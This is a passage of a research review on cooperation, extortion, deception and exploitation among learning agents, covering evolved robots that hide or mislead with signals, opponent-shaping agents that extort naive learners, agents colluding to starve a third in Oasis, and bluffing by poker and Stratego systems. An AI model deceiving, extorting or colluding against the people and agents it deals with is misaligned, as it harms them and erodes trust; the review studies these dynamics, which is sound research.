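Extortioners might seem to suffer most from local play, since they earn nothing from each other. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, found that this depends on whether agents copy or choose for themselves. They placed cooperators, defectors and extortioners on a square grid and on a network with a few highly connected members. With a benefit of 1.5, a cost of 0.5 and an extortion factor of 1.5, their formulas give the player in the row these payoffs:

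| | Against an extortioner | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 0 | 1.09 | 0 |
| **Cooperator** | 0.73 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| **Defector** | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |

When agents imitated better-scoring neighbours, extortioners always died out if conditions allowed cooperators to survive. In harsher conditions, cooperators disappeared. Defectors and extortioners then earned the same, so the winner depended on chance. Defectors usually won because they had been better at invading cooperators and were already in the majority.

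In the other version, an agent considered a different strategy and adopted it if it would score higher against the same neighbours. Clusters give such an agent no reason to cooperate, because it treats its neighbours' behaviour as fixed. With only cooperators and defectors in the game, cooperation collapsed once helping lowered the helper's score by 0.09 and raised the partner's by 1.09. Those values would easily satisfy Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule on a grid with four neighbours.

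Adding extortioners brought cooperation back, even with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. An agent surrounded by defectors loses nothing by switching to extortion, so small groups of extortioners form by chance. Agents near these groups can then do better by cooperating. With the payoffs above, an agent with two extortioners and two defectors as neighbours gets 0.45 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. As cooperators spread, defecting becomes advantageous again, and the three strategies keep displacing one another. Extortioners remained in the population permanently, and they outnumbered cooperators when the cost of cooperating was high.

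Reinforcement learning resembles the second version more than the first, because a learning agent adjusts its strategy to the opponents it has. Extortioners could therefore return when agents learn, even in a network where they die out when agents copy each other. But Szolnoki and Perc deliberately left out tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift and generous strategies. Extortioners would probably do worse against these, as they did in the later network simulations with PSO Gambler.

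### Robots that signalled, hid and misled

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, tested assortment with agents that could mislead one another. Colonies of ten simulated robots searched an arena three metres square for food. The food and a poison source both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only up close. It gained a point for each time step at the food and lost one for each step at the poison. Each robot had a blue light that the others could see. Only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

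Each robot's controller was a neural network with 30 connections, set at random in the first generation. The researchers evolved 100 colonies for 500 generations and repeated each experiment 20 times. They varied whether a colony consisted of clones or unrelated robots, and whether the next generation came from the best 20% of individual robots or the best 20% of colonies.

| | Best individuals reproduce | Best colonies reproduce |
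|---|---|---|
| **Clones** | Useful signals | Useful signals, best performance |
| **Unrelated robots** | Misleading signals | Useful signals |

The clones selected by colony developed two kinds of signal. In 12 runs, robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those runs they avoided blue light. Signalling food worked better, averaging about 260 points compared with 197. Even so, no population switched between the two in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have disrupted communication.

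Among unrelated robots selected as individuals, every run produced robots that tended to light up away from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs, robots still approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved before the misleading signals. Early robots flashed at random, and since they gathered around the food, following the light was a good way to find it. Robots that lit up elsewhere could then exploit the attraction. Colonies of these unrelated robots collected less food than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled.

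In 2009, Mitri, Floreano and Keller studied this case more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. When they forced robots to flash at random, the light became a reliable guide to food and the robots' attraction to it kept growing. When the flashing could evolve, the information in the light peaked at generation 16 and then fell sharply. By generation 53, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison or anywhere else.

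The light never stopped giving information about where the food was, though. Towards the end, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. As fewer robots lit up near the food, the light became less informative and robots responded to it less. A robot that revealed the food therefore lost less by doing so, and selection against revealing it weakened. So many robots were at the food that their occasional flashes still made the light useful to follow.

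This means much of what evolved is better described as concealment than lying. It also shows why exploitation through signals can limit itself, since a misleading signal works only while others respond to it, and they respond only if it is right often enough.

In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller later varied relatedness in five steps, from groups of unrelated robots to groups of clones, while always selecting individuals. Signals became more reliable and robots found more food as relatedness rose, with no clear gain in performance above a relatedness of 0.75. Among robots that couldn't see blue light, relatedness made no significant difference to performance, which is strong evidence that communication caused the effect. How often robots signalled was a poor guide to how reliable their signals were, so counting the messages agents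 exchange would be a bad test of their honesty.

Selecting whole colonies discouraged deception even among unrelated robots, because a robot that misled its companions lowered the colony score on which its own reproduction depended. Training for Capture the Flag applied the same principle by copying agents according to team results. But group selection also rewards members that contribute nothing. Among the colonies with disabled lights, those made up of unrelated robots and selected as a group performed worst, probably because poor foragers in a good colony reproduced alongside good ones. A developer who scores only teams loses some of the information needed to improve individual agents.

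### What self-play amounts to

An agent playing its own copy seems to have perfect assortment. Whether it gets the benefit depends on how the algorithm uses the result. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and its partner with probability q. With the usual payoffs, the agent expects

1 + 4q − p − pq.

If the algorithm scores each policy against its own copy, then q always equals p and the score is 1 + 3p − p². This rises from 1 when the agent always defects to 3 when it always cooperates. Selecting policies by this score would therefore favour cooperation, as Hamilton's rule predicts with r = 1.

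Ordinary self-play treats the copy as a fixed opponent. The learner's update depends on how its payoff would change if p changed and q stayed the same. That rate of change is −1 − q, which is always negative. At p = q = 0.5, cooperating more loses the learner 1.5 points per unit of p, although it would gain 2 if the copy changed too. The learner defects a little more, the copy receives the same update, and this repeats until both always defect. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) deliberately computes each player's incentive with the others held fixed, even though all the players share one set of weights, because finding an equilibrium requires it.

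Experiments with evolved and trained agents are consistent with the calculation. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots that always worked with a clone evolved to help their partner. Robots with random partners evolved to help less often than they would have by accident. By contrast, *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) trained agents by ordinary self-play in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents could have learned tit for tat or win-stay, lose-shift, but they cooperated reliably only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always the better move.

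A learner that trains against its copy can get the protection of assortment if it accounts for the copy changing with it. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves that, in a symmetric game, this is equivalent to rewarding each player for the sum of both players' rewards. In a zero-sum game that sum is always zero, so the agent would learn nothing. StarCraft and Go agents therefore have to treat their copies as opponents to beat, and a developer who reuses their training method in a bargaining game loses the benefit of assortment.

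*Best Response Shaping* combines this kind of self-play with training against an opponent that learns the best response to the agent. Without the self-play, agents trained on exact payoffs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learned to extort. Self-play discourages extortion because agents that extort do badly against copies of themselves.

An agent's partner can also fall between a fixed opponent and an exact copy. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) shows how agents may cooperate even in a single round if they can observe how similar they are. Under matchmaking based on past cooperation, by contrast, agents cooperate to get better partners later. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) develops a related theory for language models, with similarity running from 0 to 1. At 0, its equilibria are ordinary Nash equilibria, and at 1, exact copies must play whichever shared strategy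 is best for both. If an agent expects its partner to match a switch to defection with probability r, defecting from mutual cooperation yields 5 − 4r instead of 3. Defecting therefore has no advantage once r reaches 1/2, the same threshold at which assortment lets cooperators take over.

An agent that plays a copy of itself has no reason to exploit its partner, but the two still have to find a way to cooperate. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* paired simulated hunters with their own clones in a game where a hunter could catch a hare alone or the pair could catch a more valuable stag together. Of 30 populations that started out hunting hares, only four evolved to hunt stags.

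A good score against a copy doesn't show how an agent treats others. In the ultimatum game, an agent that demands 90% and accepts 10% does as well against its copy as a fair agent does, but it will take 90% from anyone who accepts that split. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), an agent called DUOS played its own copy in 40% of training and other opponents in the rest. It learned to cooperate with its copy, but it made simpler learners more cooperative and then exploited them.

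Even an agent with no tendency to exploit may behave differently with unfamiliar partners. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), large language models always cooperated with their own copies and with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the researchers paired them with a smaller model that usually defected, both sides came to defect. The large models were responding to a defector rather than taking advantage of a cooperator, but tests against copies alone would not have revealed the change.

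## Do learning populations in social dilemmas become selfish?

Most agents in the last two sections had fixed strategies, which spread only when others copied them. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also change their own strategies, and in social dilemmas this usually pushes them towards defection. Copying the most successful agents doesn't reverse this by itself.

### Why nobody cleans the river

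The usual test case is a grid-world game called Cleanup. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which five players pick apples worth 1 point each. Waste builds up in nearby water, and apples grow more slowly as the water gets dirtier. Players can clean the water, but they have to leave the orchard to do it and earn no points for cleaning. Each game starts with no apples and water too dirty for any to grow, so nobody can score by picking apples until someone cleans. Players can also tag one another, which takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target.

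Suppose one agent's cleaning produces ten extra apples, which all five agents share equally. The cleaner gets only two, and they arrive later, which makes it hard for the learning algorithm to connect them with the cleaning. If the cleaner could have picked three apples in the time it spent cleaning, it learns to pick apples instead. Once all five agents have learned this, the apples stop growing.

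The threat of retaliation could keep agents cleaning. But *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) points out that the consequences of defecting depend partly on what the other agents learn from it. Those consequences may come too late to appear in the experience the defector learns from.

According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), two learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma may cooperate often, occasionally or never, depending on how fast they learn and how much they value future rewards. In Cleanup, though, selfish learners reliably fail to cooperate. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, found that such agents at first tagged one another so often that their scores were negative.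 They soon stopped tagging, but they never learned to keep the water clean. They weren't exploiting anyone either, because there were no cleaners to exploit.

### Evolving what agents value

Wang and colleagues tested whether selection could give agents a reason to clean. They used population-based training with 50 agents, five of which played in each game. Each agent learned from its game points plus an internal reward, which a tiny neural network calculated from how much each player had recently earned. Evolution changed these reward networks more slowly than learning changed the agents' behaviour, and it could act on an agent only after that agent had trained for 4 million steps.

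The experiment varied who played together and how the reward networks evolved. Agents were matched either at random or assortatively, with others that had recently been about as cooperative. In Cleanup, cooperativeness was measured by how long an agent had spent cleaning in its last game.

An agent had no reward network, its own network or a shared one. An agent's own network spread according to that agent's points. When the network was shared, all five players in a game used the same one. Shared networks formed a separate population and spread according to the group's total points, although the agents' policies still spread according to individual points.

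The second game, Harvest, has apples but no water to clean. The apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby, and not at all once a patch is empty.

| Matchmaking | Reward network | Group's points in Cleanup | Group's points in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| **Random** | Individual | No better | Moderately better |
| **Assortative** | None | No better | No better |
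| **Assortative** | Individual | Very high | Very high |
| **Random** | Shared | Very high | Very high |

The 400 points in Harvest are what a group gets by stripping the apples as fast as it can, so ordinary population-based training produced selfish populations in both games. Letting agents evolve their own internal rewards barely helped under random matchmaking, because a reward network that made its agent do the cleaning helped rival agents as much as its own.

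It is more surprising that assortative matchmaking failed without reward networks, since in the previous section's models it was enough for cooperators to meet one another. But agents in those models never learned. Here, an agent that copies the weights of one that cleans often keeps learning from the reward for apples alone, so it probably soon stops cleaning. If it also inherited a reward for other agents' success, it would still have a reason to clean.

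Assortative matchmaking also depended on a measure of cooperativeness the researchers chose by hand. In Harvest, they counted an agent as cooperative if it earned less than the group's average, so an agent that was just bad at picking apples would also have counted as cooperative.

Shared reward networks needed no such measure, because everyone in a game had the same network and it could not gain by making its users exploit players with a more generous one. Selecting whole colonies discouraged deception among Floreano and colleagues' robots for a similar reason. In Cleanup, evolution produced a simple solution that mostly rewarded agents when others earned points. Harvest seemed to need a more complicated combination of preferences.

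This early result comes from two small grid worlds in which every agent could see exactly how much the others had earned. The published error bars measure differences between agents in a population, so they don't show how often a repeated run would succeed. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) explores a similar idea by rewarding agents for the success of their relatives. Its experiments on networks agree with Hamilton's rule, but it leaves richer environments to future work.

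### Mixing preferences

Researchers can also write social preferences into the reward by hand. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Each agent had a preferred division of rewards, expressed as an angle. An agent with preferred angle θ* learned to maximise

r − w · |θ* − θ|, where θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward).

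Here r is the agent's own reward and w sets how much the preference matters. An angle of 0° means that the agent prefers to have all the reward, 45° an equal split and 90° that everything goes to others. In some populations all agents had the same angle, and in others the angles varied around an average. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same:

| Population | Harvest points | Harvest equality | Cleanup points | Cleanup equality |
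|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 0°** | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| **All 45°** | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| **Mixed, average 45°** | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| **Mixed, average 75°** | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| **All 90°** | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

Equality was low among the pure altruists because most of them worked for the group while a few specialised in collecting the apples. This satisfied the majority's preference for giving rewards away. A high group total can therefore hide an outcome that looks like exploitation, even in a population of altruists.

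McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations learn better policies, but their experiment can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of generosity. They trained no population in which every agent had an angle of 75°, so the mixed 75° group may have succeeded because of its average angle. At 45°, the only average they tested with both mixed and uniform populations, mixing made little difference. They also ran each setting only four times, with widely varying results, and chose w by trying several values and keeping the one that gave the highest group total.

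Researchers still commonly design rewards by hand. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), for example, combines a preference for helping others with one for fair outcomes.

Agents that always share are easy to exploit, so in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) randomised how much of their rewards agents shared in each training game. Agents received only noisy information about who was sharing with whom. An agent that couldn't tell whether its partner was sharing with it had to judge by the partner's behaviour.

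Baker then tested the agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with ordinary selfish rewards. They cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. Agents trained only on selfish rewards always defected. The result held on average over ten runs, but it depended on the agents having different information. When both received the same noisy information, they learned to defect.

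Replacing an agent with one of its past versions 10% of the time, much as a league does, also helped. It made reciprocity far more stable, presumably because agents kept meeting partners that behaved differently. Playing against frozen past versions can therefore support cooperation as well as robustness, at least when the rewards also vary.

Cooperation between some agents can harm others. In Baker's survival game, Oasis, three agents competed for food that could support only two. Agents trained with random sharing died less often overall than selfish ones, but in some settings a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game. The other two had learned to work together to drive it away from the food.

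### Choosing a partner

None of these methods would work for a developer who can't control the other agents' rewards. Anastassacos and colleagues left the rewards selfish and let agents choose their partners. Before each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, every agent saw what the others had done in their last round and picked one to play. The chosen agent couldn't refuse. With random partners, the agents learned to defect and never recovered. With partner choice, training went through four phases:

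1. At first, agents chose partners badly and nearly all of them defected.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, and they mostly defected against them.
3. After about 5,000 episodes, more agents played tit for tat, so exploiters increasingly met retaliation. Mutual cooperation overtook exploitation at around 10,000 episodes.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation.

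Partner choice thus increased exploitation at first and later reduced it, because agents learned to find victims before the victims learned to retaliate. A developer who stopped training in the second phase would have ended up with mostly exploiters.

The final phase also depended on how often agents tried random moves. With too little exploration, they failed to reach cooperation even after twice as many episodes. With more, they reached cooperation sooner but cooperated less. Agents in the 14 runs saw only one past move, which left them just four possible strategies. Because only the last move was visible, an agent that punished a defector looked like a defector itself in the next round, so others were less likely to choose it.

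Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out when learning favours cooperation under a simpler rule. Two agents stay together if both cooperate, and otherwise the learner gets a new random partner. A player gets b whenever its partner cooperates, plus c whenever it defects itself. Each agent has its own probability of cooperating and doesn't respond to its partner's moves. In a match of two rounds, learning increases cooperation on average if

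b · Var > 2c,

where Var is the variance of these probabilities across the population. Cooperating in both rounds means giving up c twice. In return, the agent has a better chance of keeping a cooperative partner for the second round. This is worth something only if agents differ, because otherwise any replacement would be just as good.

The variance of a probability can't exceed ¼, so b must be more than eight times c. (The paper gives four, but eight follows from its formula.) Longer matches relax the requirement. With random partners or partners that always stay, the model population ends up defecting completely.

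In simulations of 1,000 agents with b = 3 and c = 0.1, the population split into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors. The initial variance was 0.05, slightly below the 0.067 that the formula requires, so random differences in what agents learned probably added the remaining variance. Russell and colleagues found that faster learning could also produce cooperators in a population that started out identical. Copying in population-based training makes agents more alike, which could remove the variety that partner choice depends on.

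### When each learner can extort the other

Agents can also change what their partners learn. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two methods for this. LOLA (2018) gives an agent a model of its opponent so that the agent can account for how its moves will affect the opponent's learning. M-FOS (2022) does not use such a model.

Like Press and Dyson's fixed extortioner, such an agent can exploit a naive learner, which simply adjusts to whatever has recently earned it the most reward. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that could watch a partner learn over several games. By their account, these agents learn to extort naive partners but cooperate with one another. Training therefore needs both kinds of partner, because agents facing naive learners can earn more reward by moving away from constant defection.

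Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got the same effect without separate kinds of learner. Their agents played 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, half of them against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. Nothing told an agent which partner it had. Under two different learning algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. The researchers explain this in steps, which they also tested separately:

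1. Meeting many fixed strategies teaches an agent to infer its partner's strategy during the game and switch to the best response.
2. This flexibility lets others extort the agent. When the researchers froze a flexible agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. When two of these extortioners meet, both still adapt during the game. Each responds to the other's pressure by cooperating more.
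4. The extra cooperation pays better than mutual defection, so learning reinforces it from game to game until cooperation becomes the norm.

Two fixed extortioners stay stuck at the mutual-defection payoff. Here, the agents' openness to extortion is what lets them escape that outcome.

Two further experiments support this explanation. Without the fixed strategies, the agents learned to defect. They also learned to defect when the researchers told them what kind of partner they had. An agent with this information doesn't need to infer its partner's type during the game, so its partner has less opportunity to influence it.

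The evidence is still narrow, coming from one game, small networks and ten runs per main experiment. In the separate test of two extortioners, agents trained with one of the algorithms returned to defection in some runs. That algorithm's extortioner had earned about 1.25 points a round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation, but its irregular play suggests it had found a peculiar weakness in its partner. The other algorithm's extortioner looked more like a textbook extortioner and earned only about 0.9.

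The agents' cooperation also doesn't show that they have become kind. Partway through training, they began games by trying to extort each other, and they mostly defected against fixed partners that didn't retaliate. They would probably exploit a partner that adapted to them but couldn't push back, as DUOS did with simpler learners.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), pairs of language models that learned in the ordinary way ended up defecting and earned 1 point each, whereas a model trained to shape its partner's learning brought about mutual cooperation in all five runs. But the researchers had changed the shaping model's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The experiment shows that such a model can lead a selfish learner to cooperate, but it doesn't show that the model would do so under ordinary payoffs.

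Researchers are still trying to get agents to cooperate when each learns only from its own unmodified reward. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) attempts this by having the agent model its opponent, without letting it choose its partners.

### Meeting strangers

Agents that cooperate in training may have learned to cooperate only with one another. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, checks for this by placing trained agents among unfamiliar ones. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes more than 80 tests built from 21 games, including Cleanup. The trained agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

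The researchers trained both selfish agents and prosocial ones, which shared all rewards equally during training. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In a stag hunt, for example, two types of prosocial agent scored about as well as their selfish counterparts in training, but with strangers they scored much closer to random play. They had met only cooperators, so they never learned to deal with defectors. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Even selfish agents trained directly on the test failed there. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

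More varied training partners may help. *PopGen* (2026) generated populations with deliberately different behaviour for the cooking game Overcooked. Larger populations were more varied, and agents trained with them scored higher with the unfamiliar partners they did worst with. Agents trained by self-play scored zero with their worst partners in some kitchens. But all players in Overcooked share the same reward, so nobody can gain by exploiting a partner, and the result is evidence about coordination rather than selfishness.

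A successor to the Melting Pot contest tested language-model agents in social situations where interests partly conflict. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that few agents did well across different situations and partners. Those that did tended to be adaptable, persuasive and good at following norms, though persuasion could help an agent exploit others as well as cooperate with them.

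Melting Pot's main score is similarly ambiguous. It averages only the rewards of the agents under test, so an agent that profited by exploiting strangers would score well. Leibo and colleagues also measured how the strangers fared in tests where they were the majority. On average, the strangers earned more alongside prosocial agents than selfish ones. The exceptions were games that required close teamwork, where the prosocial agents had never learned to do their share.

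## Have game-playing systems learned to deceive or prey on weak opponents?

Systems that play poker and Stratego well deceive their opponents, mainly because those games reward deception whatever the training method. An agent can play well without preying on weak opponents, however, and how much it learns to prey on them depends largely on the opponents it trains against.

### Why ideal poker play includes bluffing

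Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn analysed in 1950, is small enough to solve exactly. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player either checks, which means betting nothing, or bets one chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet can call by matching it, or fold and lose the chip already in the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

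*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) lists the game's equilibrium strategies. In these strategies, after the first player checks, the second player always bets with the king, never bets with the queen, and bets with the jack exactly one time in three. Betting with the jack is a bluff, since the jack loses every showdown.

The rate of one third comes from the position of a first player who holds the queen and faces a bet. If the second player bluffs with probability b, the bet comes from a jack with probability b/(1 + b) and otherwise from a king. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, while folding always loses 1. Calling and folding are equally good when

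(2b − 2)/(1 + b) = −1,

which gives b = 1/3. From the queen's point of view, one bet in four is then a bluff. Any other rate gives the first player something to exploit. If the second player otherwise sticks to the equilibrium strategy, the results against the best possible opponent are:

| How often the second player bluffs with the jack | Second player's average per hand |
|---|---|
| **Never** | −1/18 chip |
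| **One time in three** | +1/18 chip |
| **Always** | −1/6 chip |

The first player can safely fold the queen to every bet if the second player never bluffs, but does better to call if the second player always bluffs. In perfect play, the first player may bluff with the jack at any rate from zero to one third, provided it bets the king three times as often. Perfect play therefore allows the first player never to bluff but requires the second player to bluff sometimes. This solution follows from the rules alone, without training or a population of players.

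### Bluffing in poker, chess and Stratego systems

The poker program Libratus beat champion players in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* credits the win to its aggressive overbets, bets larger than the pot, which were not part of top-level play at the time. The reasoning from Kuhn poker suggests why overbets and bluffing go together. If a bet is s times the size of the pot, the opponent is indifferent between calling and folding when s/(1 + 2s) of such bets are bluffs. That share is 25% for a half-pot bet, as in Kuhn poker, and 40% for a bet of twice the pot. Libratus aimed for an approximate equilibrium and did not train against a league of rivals.

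Fog of War chess hides most of the opponent's pieces. Obscuro, a program that chooses its moves by searching ahead, bluffs in this game too. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a game in which Obscuro, playing White, uses its bishop to capture on a square that it knows Black is defending. Black doesn't know where White's queen is, and would risk losing its own queen by recapturing.

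In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are and the higher rank usually wins. The exception is the weak Spy, which captures the top-ranked 10 if it attacks first. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepNash for this game by self-play alone. To stop the agent from cycling through strategies, they repeated three steps:

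1. **Change the rewards.** The agent loses reward for departing from a reference policy and gains reward when its opponent does.
2. **Learn until the policy settles.** Moves become more likely in proportion to their advantage over the average move.
3. **Update the reference.** The settled policy becomes the new reference policy.

In small zero-sum games, this procedure provably converges to an equilibrium. The second step applies the standard equation of evolutionary game theory to possible moves competing within one policy rather than to agents competing in a population.

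DeepNash bluffed in online matches against people. In one, it chased an 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a rank-2 piece, as a player might with the 10. The opponent attacked the Scout with its Spy and lost the Spy. In another match, an opponent attacked DeepNash's unrevealed 10 with an 8, apparently mistaking the 10 for a weaker piece. DeepNash also chose not to capture a 6 with its 9, probably to keep the 9 hidden.

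Both opponents acted on false beliefs. It is harder to establish whether DeepNash caused those beliefs intentionally, as the stricter definition of deception requires. DeepNash has no explicit model of its opponent's beliefs, and Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "bluffing" for convenience, to describe how the moves look to a human observer.

A later system, Ataraxos, also learned by self-play, and it searches ahead during games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Players noticed that it used some bluffs less often than people do and used others that people consider far too risky. They also found it hard to identify its pieces from how they moved. When the randomness in its play fell too quickly during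 training, the agent often became easy to exploit.

Sokota and colleagues doubt that DeepNash reached the top human level. Most strong players had left the website where it won 42 of 50 matches, and it later lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced at a world championship. Some of its bluffs may therefore have worked only because its opponents were weaker. That explanation doesn't fit Ataraxos, whose opponent had 20 games to learn its habits.

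The best evidence that the game causes the bluffing comes from Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score and each can see everyone's cards except their own. Sokota and colleagues trained agents to play it with the same general methods that had produced bluffing, but with different settings. These agents cooperated closely, averaging 24.65 out of 25 points in the two-player game. Misleading a partner in Hanabi lowers both players' score, so self-play doesn't reward it.

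### The price of exploiting a weak player

Ataraxos evaluates its moves as if its opponent used the same strategy. It can punish a bad move, but it doesn't tailor its strategy to a particular player's habits. This is safe but can miss opportunities. For example, one flawed player in Murgoci and colleagues' version of Kuhn poker always bluffs with the jack and always calls with the queen. Averaged over both seats, an equilibrium strategy breaks exactly even against this player, while the best response earns a quarter of a chip per hand.

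But a best response can lose heavily if the opponent plays differently than expected. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed a compromise, the restricted Nash response. A player who suspects that its opponent uses strategy M assumes that the opponent plays M with probability p and otherwise plays whatever would hurt the player most. The restricted Nash response is the player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the modification as a chance event at the start of the game whose outcome only the opponent sees.

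Take rock-paper-scissors against an opponent suspected of always playing rock. Working through the definition gives three answers, depending on p:

| p | Restricted Nash response | Average gain if the suspicion is right | Average loss against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 1/3** | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| **1/3 to 2/3** | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| **Above 2/3** | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

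Playing some rock protects against an opponent who switches to scissors. The middle strategy earns two thirds of the available gain at a third of the risk. Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response always makes this kind of trade efficiently, meaning that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against M.

They tested the idea in two-player Texas Hold'em, using models of several poker programs. One of these programs, A60, was very weak. The results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750:

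| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| **Approximate equilibrium** | 93 | 0 |
| **Restricted Nash response to A60** | 582 | −45 |
| **Approximate best response to A60** | 2,170 | −701 |

The best response did extremely well against A60 and lost to every other program. The restricted response gave up most of that profit but still earned six times as much from A60 as the equilibrium strategy did.

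In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), an agent chooses p as it gathers evidence about an opponent. Before using a new strategy, the agent calculates the most it could lose on average, and rejects the strategy if this exceeds a set limit. A mistaken model of the opponent can then reduce the agent's winnings but can't raise its worst average loss above the limit. Against one flawed opponent in Leduc hold'em, a six-card game with two rounds of betting, setting p to 0.5 produced a strategy that gained 46% as much as the best response and was 6% as exploitable.

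None of these methods needs a training population. The agent exploits weak players because its programmers told it to look for weaknesses.

### Training against flawed opponents

Agents can also learn to look for weaknesses by training against players that have them. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 43 hand-written bots, mostly from programming contests held around 2000. Some bots are deliberately bad, such as one that always plays rock. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, with 1 point for each round won and −1 for each round lost.

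PopRL trains an agent partly against random bots and partly against another agent that is learning in the same way. The other learner looks for weaknesses that the agent develops while learning to beat the bots. The idea comes from the restricted Nash response, with the bots in place of the strategy the opponent is suspected of playing. PopRL also trains the agent to identify which opponent it is facing.

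| Player | Average score against the bots | Largest average loss to any bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Greenberg, the best bot** | 288 | 4 |
| **PopRL** | 258 | 11 |
| **Iocaine, the second-best bot** | 255 | 5 |
| **Language model with no training in the game** | 201 | 46 |
| **PopRL's learning algorithm, without bots in training** | 16 | 9 |
| **Random moves** | 0 | 9 |
| **DeepNash's training method** | −10 to −5 | 20 to 40 |

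The low score without bots is strong evidence that the opponents matter. Two agents using PopRL's underlying algorithm scored at most 16 points when they trained only against each other. An agent using the same algorithm reached 220 when it trained only against the bots, because it had far more mistakes to learn from.

Part of that score came from having trained against the same bots. When Lanctot and colleagues kept ten bots out of training, the agent averaged 120 to 130 points against them. This is much less than 220, but still far more than agents trained without bots earned, so the agent had learned something general about exploiting predictable players.

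PopRL's resistance to exploitation is less certain. It lost at most 11 points to any bot, about the same as random play, but these matches don't reveal every weakness. A bot's largest loss to another bot was on average only 75% of what a specially trained opponent could win against it.

AlphaExploitem applies a similar idea to poker. Its opponents come from a league of its highest-rated past versions, a wider collection of past versions, and a set of hand-written players with obvious faults, such as folding too often or betting on almost anything. The agent also has a memory of previous hands against the same opponent. Murgoci and colleagues tested it against the flawed players it had trained with and against unfamiliar ones. The scores below are in big blinds per hand, the standard unit of betting, and the last row averages the best possible score against each opponent:

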